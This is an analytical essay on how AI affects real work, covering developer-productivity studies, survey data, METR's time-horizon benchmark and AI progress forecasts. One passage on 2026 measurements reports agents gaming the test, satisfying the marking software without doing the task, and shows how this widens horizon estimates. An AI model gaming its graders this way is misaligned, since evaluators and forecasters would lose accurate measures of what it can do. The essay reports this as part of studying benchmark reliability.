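Software companies have some of the most detailed records of AI use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. His measure was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

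The company reached its target after ten months. Developers who were active in a given month submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests before the announcement and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that reviewers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise.

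AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for company-wide trends using coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. Two other methods gave average increases of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero, though the researchers argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

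Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and had roughly doubled after nine months, so a short study would have measured only the initial increase. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the estimate for older ones was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed down experienced programmers on large, mature projects.

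As reviewers struggled to keep up, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review filled much of the gap. The rate of undone changes stayed steady, which is some reassurance about quality, but it would not reflect faults that nobody had noticed yet. He and colleagues also have no measure of the value of the additional code. They regard their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on spending.

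In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed developers' work further, to the software they release. They studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and matched each AI user with someone similarly active a year earlier. The figures are estimates of the effect of using all three generations of tools: automatic completion of code, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

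| Measure of output | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to the human work needed at later stages, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, shows why this matters. If A is the amount of code, H is the human work that follows, and both start at 1, then:

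output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Raising A to 2.8 while H stays the same increases output by 24%. Even unlimited code would increase it by only 26%. The result changes if AI also takes over the later work, and Demirer and colleagues expect the future effect to depend partly on whether it does.

The study also covers four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in some marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data cannot separate these explanations. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, which may be useful without ever being released publicly.

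### Agents spread, earnings barely move

For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people. Among respondents at companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Only 37% of all respondents attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to AI. Tinkoff and colleagues call that share essentially unchanged; it was 39% in the previous edition, McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025* (2025).

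The 37% figure reflects respondents' opinions, not audited accounts, though people often repeat it as a finding that 37% of companies profit from AI. An executive may not know what earnings would have been without AI. The question also doesn't measure the size of any effect, so the share could stay at 37% while the companies in it gained much more than before. But the share of respondents who attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and called its impact significant was also flat, at only about 6%.

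Individuals were much more positive, and 80% said that AI had improved their own productivity. Some of them are probably mistaken, as the programmers in METR's first trial were. Others may have saved time that their employer has not turned into lower costs or higher sales. The share of respondents who predicted in 2025 that AI would shrink their organisation's workforce was about twice the share who reported in 2026 that it had.

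### Weak systems or slow adoption

None of these records shows by itself why the benefits are modest. Ignoring later bottlenecks, the share of an organisation's work that AI completes is:

share completed = share of tasks on which people try AI × AI's success rate on them

An organisation that tries AI on 20% of its tasks and succeeds on 90% of those completes 18% of its tasks with AI. One that tries it on 90% and succeeds on 20% of those also completes 18%. The first could benefit greatly from wider use, while the second needs a better system. Measuring the rates of use and success separately would help distinguish these cases, but the two rates also affect each other, since people stop trying a tool that keeps failing.

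He and colleagues had a version of this problem even with detailed logs. They tried to determine whether developers improved because they had learned to use AI or because newer models were better. But people were also using AI more as each new model arrived, and when the researchers tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University distinguish the invention of new AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption and diffusion, as people and organisations change how they work. The later stages can take decades even when the invention is excellent. Factories gained little from electricity until owners redesigned their buildings and reorganised work to suit it. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against treating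 the number of users as a measure of how much people use AI. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only an estimated 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

They also expect unreliability to slow adoption, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so their account does not require AI to be reliable already. Patel, who interviewed Karpathy, attributes slow adoption more to weak capability. He has argued that if AI workers matched human ones, companies would take them on quickly, because they could read a company's internal documents within minutes and would be less risky to hire than a new employee. On this view, people who blame slow diffusion are making excuses for systems that cannot yet do the work.

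The opposing reading is based first on the rapid growth of AI companies' revenue. Anthropic reported that its annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by that August. Customers who continue to pay after months of use have seen the failures that a launch video leaves out, so their payments are better evidence of usefulness than a first purchase. Spending on the coding agent Claude Code also rose at the company He and colleagues studied, from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. In McKinsey's survey, most respondents expected their organisation to invest more in AI, and 32% said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents.

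Such payments show that many customers find AI useful, but a tool can be worth buying even if it helps only a little. If a developer costs an employer $15,000 a month, a productivity gain of less than 6% covers an $856 bill. Much of the money may also go to a few kinds of work, such as programming, so revenue can grow rapidly while AI remains unreliable at most other jobs. Wide use doesn't prove quality either, especially when the buyer is not the user. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite a widely deployed hospital system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed 67% of cases while raising alarms for 18% of patients.

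Low measured benefits are equally weak evidence that AI is useless. If a company spends as much on AI as it saves, its earnings do not change, although its employees may finish the same work sooner. A company still paying to retrain staff and rebuild its procedures may earn less for a while.

The two explanations are easier to tell apart for robotaxis. Waymo had hoped to open in London by September 2026, but it lacked a permit and the city's transport authority had not issued operating guidelines, so Auto Express now expects a launch no earlier than 2027. That delay is about permission, unlike the freeway ban, which is about what the cars did. Outsiders can tell the difference because regulators explain their decisions and collect figures on rides, collisions and remote help. Employers could keep similar records of how often people try an AI agent on each kind of task, how often they accept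 its work and how long they spend correcting it.

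## How the gap enters forecasts of AI progress

Few employers publish records like these, so people who forecast AI progress rely mainly on benchmarks. Their favourite series, from METR, tracks each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. If METR's tasks are unlike ordinary work, a forecaster who relies on them may overestimate what systems can do now, misjudge how fast they are improving, or both.

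### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Identifying which of four files contains a shell script takes a person about three seconds, while greatly speeding up a program that tests share-trading strategies takes eight hours. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, though the researchers had to estimate it for 21 tasks.

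Models then attempted each task about eight times, and software marked each attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted this curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon (the value of t at which its chance of success is 50%), and β determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour horizon and β = 1 would complete 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks.

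Finally, they plotted each leading model's horizon against its release date. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. On a logarithmic scale the points lie near a straight line, which means exponential growth. The horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, 95% confidence interval 166 to 240). Growth may have sped up in 2024, and later estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

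METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects some common misreadings. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can work alone. It also doesn't mean the model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

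The trend is more certain than any single horizon, because a suite with unusually easy tasks raises all the models' horizons together. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time.

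In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that equal steps on METR's scale are not equally hard for models. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty for AI barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 had a horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024. Most of that tenfold increase fell within the easy range, so it probably overstates how much models improved, though later increases do not have this problem.

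### The figures in 2026

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. But models soon became too good for the larger set as well. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

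Cheating made the uncertainty worse. An agent can sometimes satisfy the marking software without doing the task, so METR's staff review suspicious runs and decide how to score them. In June, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours under the strictest treatment of cheating and over 270 hours under the most lenient. That is about a 24-fold difference, equal to about 18 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. METR did not consider either figure robust. Few tasks in the suite were long enough to test such a model, so the scoring of a small number of runs could change the estimate substantially.

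Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update METR published in November, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

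### From half the time to nearly every time

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to the excitement about Mythos Preview, Marcus objects that a graph requiring only 50% success does not address reliability. Many uses of AI require much higher success rates. Requiring a higher rate would shorten the horizon by an amount that depends on how failures are spread across tasks.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple answer in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of surviving then halves with each additional 50% horizon, just as a radioactive substance halves with each half-life:

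chance of success = 2^(−t / h)

The longest task it can complete with a success rate of q is therefore:

horizon at success rate q = h × log₂(1/q)

If an agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of task length, its 80% success horizon is 0.32 of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. Similarly, an agent with a 95% chance of success on each step fails more than half of twenty-step tasks.

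Ord found that this model explained METR's early results fairly well, but it is too generous to Claude Opus 4.5. On METR's original suite, that model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, compared with 93 minutes under the half-life model. Extending each curve to higher success rates gives very different results:

| Success rate | Half-life model | METR's type of curve |
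|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 44 min | 7 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 7 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations, not measurements. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 2% of short tasks were impossible to pass, even a perfect agent would never reach 99%.

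METR's description of GPT-5 suggests why the half-life model can fail. If an AI system always fails at some fairly short tasks and always succeeds at some long ones, its average success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so it can have a long 50% horizon and a short 80% one. A user who knows which tasks it handles well may find it more reliable than the 80% horizon suggests.

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. If the horizon at every success rate doubles every four months, the 99% horizon reaches Opus 4.5's 50% horizon in about two years under the half-life model, but in almost four under METR's curve. Kwa and colleagues' data support equal doubling times at least up to 80%. Their 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. For Opus 4.5, however, the 80% horizon was nearly 11 times shorter. Reliability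 may have begun to lag further behind, though a single model does not establish a new trend.

### A lower level or a slower trend

Stricter judges also shorten the horizon. When METR had software maintainers review patches that had passed automatic tests, the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from about 50 minutes to 8. That is a gap in level, since it concerns what the model could do at one time. If later models have the same gap, they reach any given horizon on mergeable code at a later date, but progress is just as fast:

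delay = doubling time × log₂(size of gap)

A gap of 50 to 8 is 2.6 doublings, or about 11 months at a four-month doubling time. Even a large gap therefore causes a fairly short delay if it stays constant. Kwa and colleagues write that even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend would lead to agents doing weeks-long software tasks within a decade.

A growing gap is more serious because it makes real progress slower than the benchmark suggests. Suppose that a model has a benchmark horizon of 16 hours, and a forecaster wants to know when agents will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The delay then depends heavily on whether the horizon for ordinary work doubles as quickly as the benchmark's:

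| Assumption about ordinary work | Horizon now | Doubling time | Time until 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the benchmark | 16 hours | 4 months | 14 months |
| Constant gap | 2.6 hours | 4 months | 24 months |
| Growing gap | 2.6 hours | 8 months | 48 months |

METR's early evidence supports a constant gap. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task is novel or the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves, with no sign of a plateau. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Time horizons differed greatly between domains but followed similar exponential trends. METR considered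 much of this data less robust.

Critics reply that even the messier tasks are too tidy. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences from real work that METR itself acknowledges: the tasks can be scored automatically, involve no other agents, rarely require using a limited resource sparingly, and rarely penalise mistakes. He also argues that the human completion times come from a small, unrepresentative sample, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

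METR accepts much of the criticism of the tasks. It says that most jobs do not consist of well-specified tasks that software can score, and that agents perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. It also warns that its estimates of how long tasks take humans are based on people with little prior context. In a small experiment on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix the same problems, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A two-hour horizon may therefore mean only 7 to 24 minutes of work for someone who knows the project.

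Witkin is right that the graph cannot show when companies will be able to replace their staff, but "almost nothing" is an overstatement. Unrepresentative human times affect the trend only if the bias changes with the length of the task, and successive models have completed longer software tasks. His objection is strongest for other occupations. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some job were 1,000 times shorter than the one for software but grew equally fast, it would reach any given length about 40 months later, though METR's data provide little evidence that it would grow equally fast.

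Capability may also grow more slowly in some kinds of work. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Developers can use these checks to train models by trial and error, so progress may not have sped up as much in work that lacks them. METR's November results on judgement fit this explanation, but a weak result at one date shows a lower level of performance and cannot show whether improvement is slower.

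### What developers' own records show

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap is large and growing. He compares estimated METR horizons with records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as the same models' horizons on OpenAI's tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. For the leading model on 1 September, he estimates a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's tasks. This implies that OpenAI's agents would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

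However, Naam gets the 26.7 hours from a conversion of scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, not from a METR measurement. The figure is also well above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its own measurements unreliable. The ratio could be much too high even if OpenAI's figures are accurate. His conclusion about growth also depends on the success rate he chose.

OpenAI's records make it possible to check this roughly. From March to October 2026, by OpenAI's estimates, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to these rates, with typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups, gives the following horizons:

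| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The time horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's recent trend, while the horizon at 80% success hardly grew. METR's critics and defenders could therefore both be right about the same agents, with critics looking at dependable performance and defenders at what agents manage half the time.

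This calculation is only suggestive, because it rests on two groups of tasks and the 80% figures extrapolate to tasks much shorter than either. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress. Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks are impossible, which matters most at high success rates. If an agent lacked the information or permission to do one task in six, it would have to complete 96% of the others to reach 80% overall. Providing the missing information or permission might then raise the 80% horizon more than a better model would.

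Whether an agent succeeds can depend as much on the kind of task as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks that involved launching them, and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models. A forecast that applied one average time horizon to all three kinds of task would be wrong about most of them.

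The evidence strongly supports a large gap between the level of performance on benchmarks and in real work. For software and research tasks at 50% success, the trend in real work seems close to the benchmark trend, so delaying a benchmark-based forecast by about a year is a reasonable first correction. The gap may well be growing for work that requires high reliability or depends on judgement, but the records are too short and too few to estimate how fast.

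### How AI Futures allows for the gap

Witkin notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate much of their own research and build superhuman systems within a few years. One of its methods was to estimate when models would match top experts on a benchmark of machine-learning research, then add time for what the benchmark left out, such as larger projects and slower feedback.

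The group's later model accounts for the gap differently, through the time horizon a system would need on tasks like METR's before it could take over the programming at an AI company. A forecaster who thinks that these tasks are much easier than real work can set a longer required horizon. At a constant four-month doubling time, requiring a horizon six times as long makes the forecast date about ten months later. The group's April 2026 update used a recent doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

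This method mainly corrects for a gap that stays the same size. If the gap between METR's tasks and real work were growing, the method would still predict automation too early unless the forecaster also lengthened the doubling time or kept raising the required horizon. AI Futures allows that each doubling may take less time than the last, in which case any fixed allowance for the gap would delay the forecast date by less. METR tested such a pattern in its data up to March 2025 and found that ordinary exponential growth fitted much better. METR thinks the trend could speed up or slow down in future, since AI may accelerate research and growth in computing power may slow.

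### Forecasts that were too fast and too slow

When AI Futures graded the *AI 2027* scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario expected agents to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best published score was still 80.9% in February 2026. The benchmark's faulty tests may explain part of that miss.

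Later evidence was more favourable to the scenario. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the finding as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. He puts this several months ahead of *AI 2027*. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate also draws on Epoch AI's index, so progress at ordinary work may not have been as fast.

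Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made the opposite mistake. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March she judged this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. At a four-month doubling time, 12 hours in February would become about 68 by December. That calculation is uncertain because the 12-hour estimate had a wide interval, but her forecast allowed for only one more doubling in ten months.

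Experts have often been too cautious as well. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions). In 2026, it reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

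Experts who underestimate progress on benchmarks have not necessarily set those dates too late. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of skill in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. A system could exceed every forecast on coding tests but still lack the reliability or judgement for many of those jobs. But if the experts chose their dates because they expected slow progress on benchmarks, they should move them earlier.

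### Questions about scores and questions about use

Part of the split comes from what forecasters try to predict. Cotra and the institute's experts were too cautious about benchmarks, while forecasts about the results people get from AI have often been too optimistic. Economists expected AI to reduce the time experienced programmers needed for tasks in METR's trial by 39%, but it increased that time by 19%. Specialists overestimated how many beginners would complete the core tasks in the biology laboratory, with or without AI. In McKinsey's surveys, about twice as many respondents predicted a smaller workforce as reported one a year later.

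This pattern makes sense if benchmark progress comes partly from efforts aimed at benchmarks. Scores can then rise faster than general performance improves, while the time people spend explaining tasks and checking answers reduces the gains at work. A forecaster could easily predict too small a rise in benchmark scores and too large an effect on work.

But the wording of the questions does not explain every case. Some of the split also reflects who made the forecasts and which results commentators later chose to discuss. *AI 2027* was too optimistic about a benchmark, and it predicted much faster progress than most experts expected. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected AI to accelerate Anthropic's research substantially, so experts can also underestimate effects on real work. Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators likewise expected agents to get stuck on the engineering in open-ended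 research, but the agents did not.

A better test would ask the same forecasters both kinds of question about the same models and date, such as what the models will score on a benchmark and how often an employer would accept their work. The answers can be very different. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that topped its Capabilities Index, on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.
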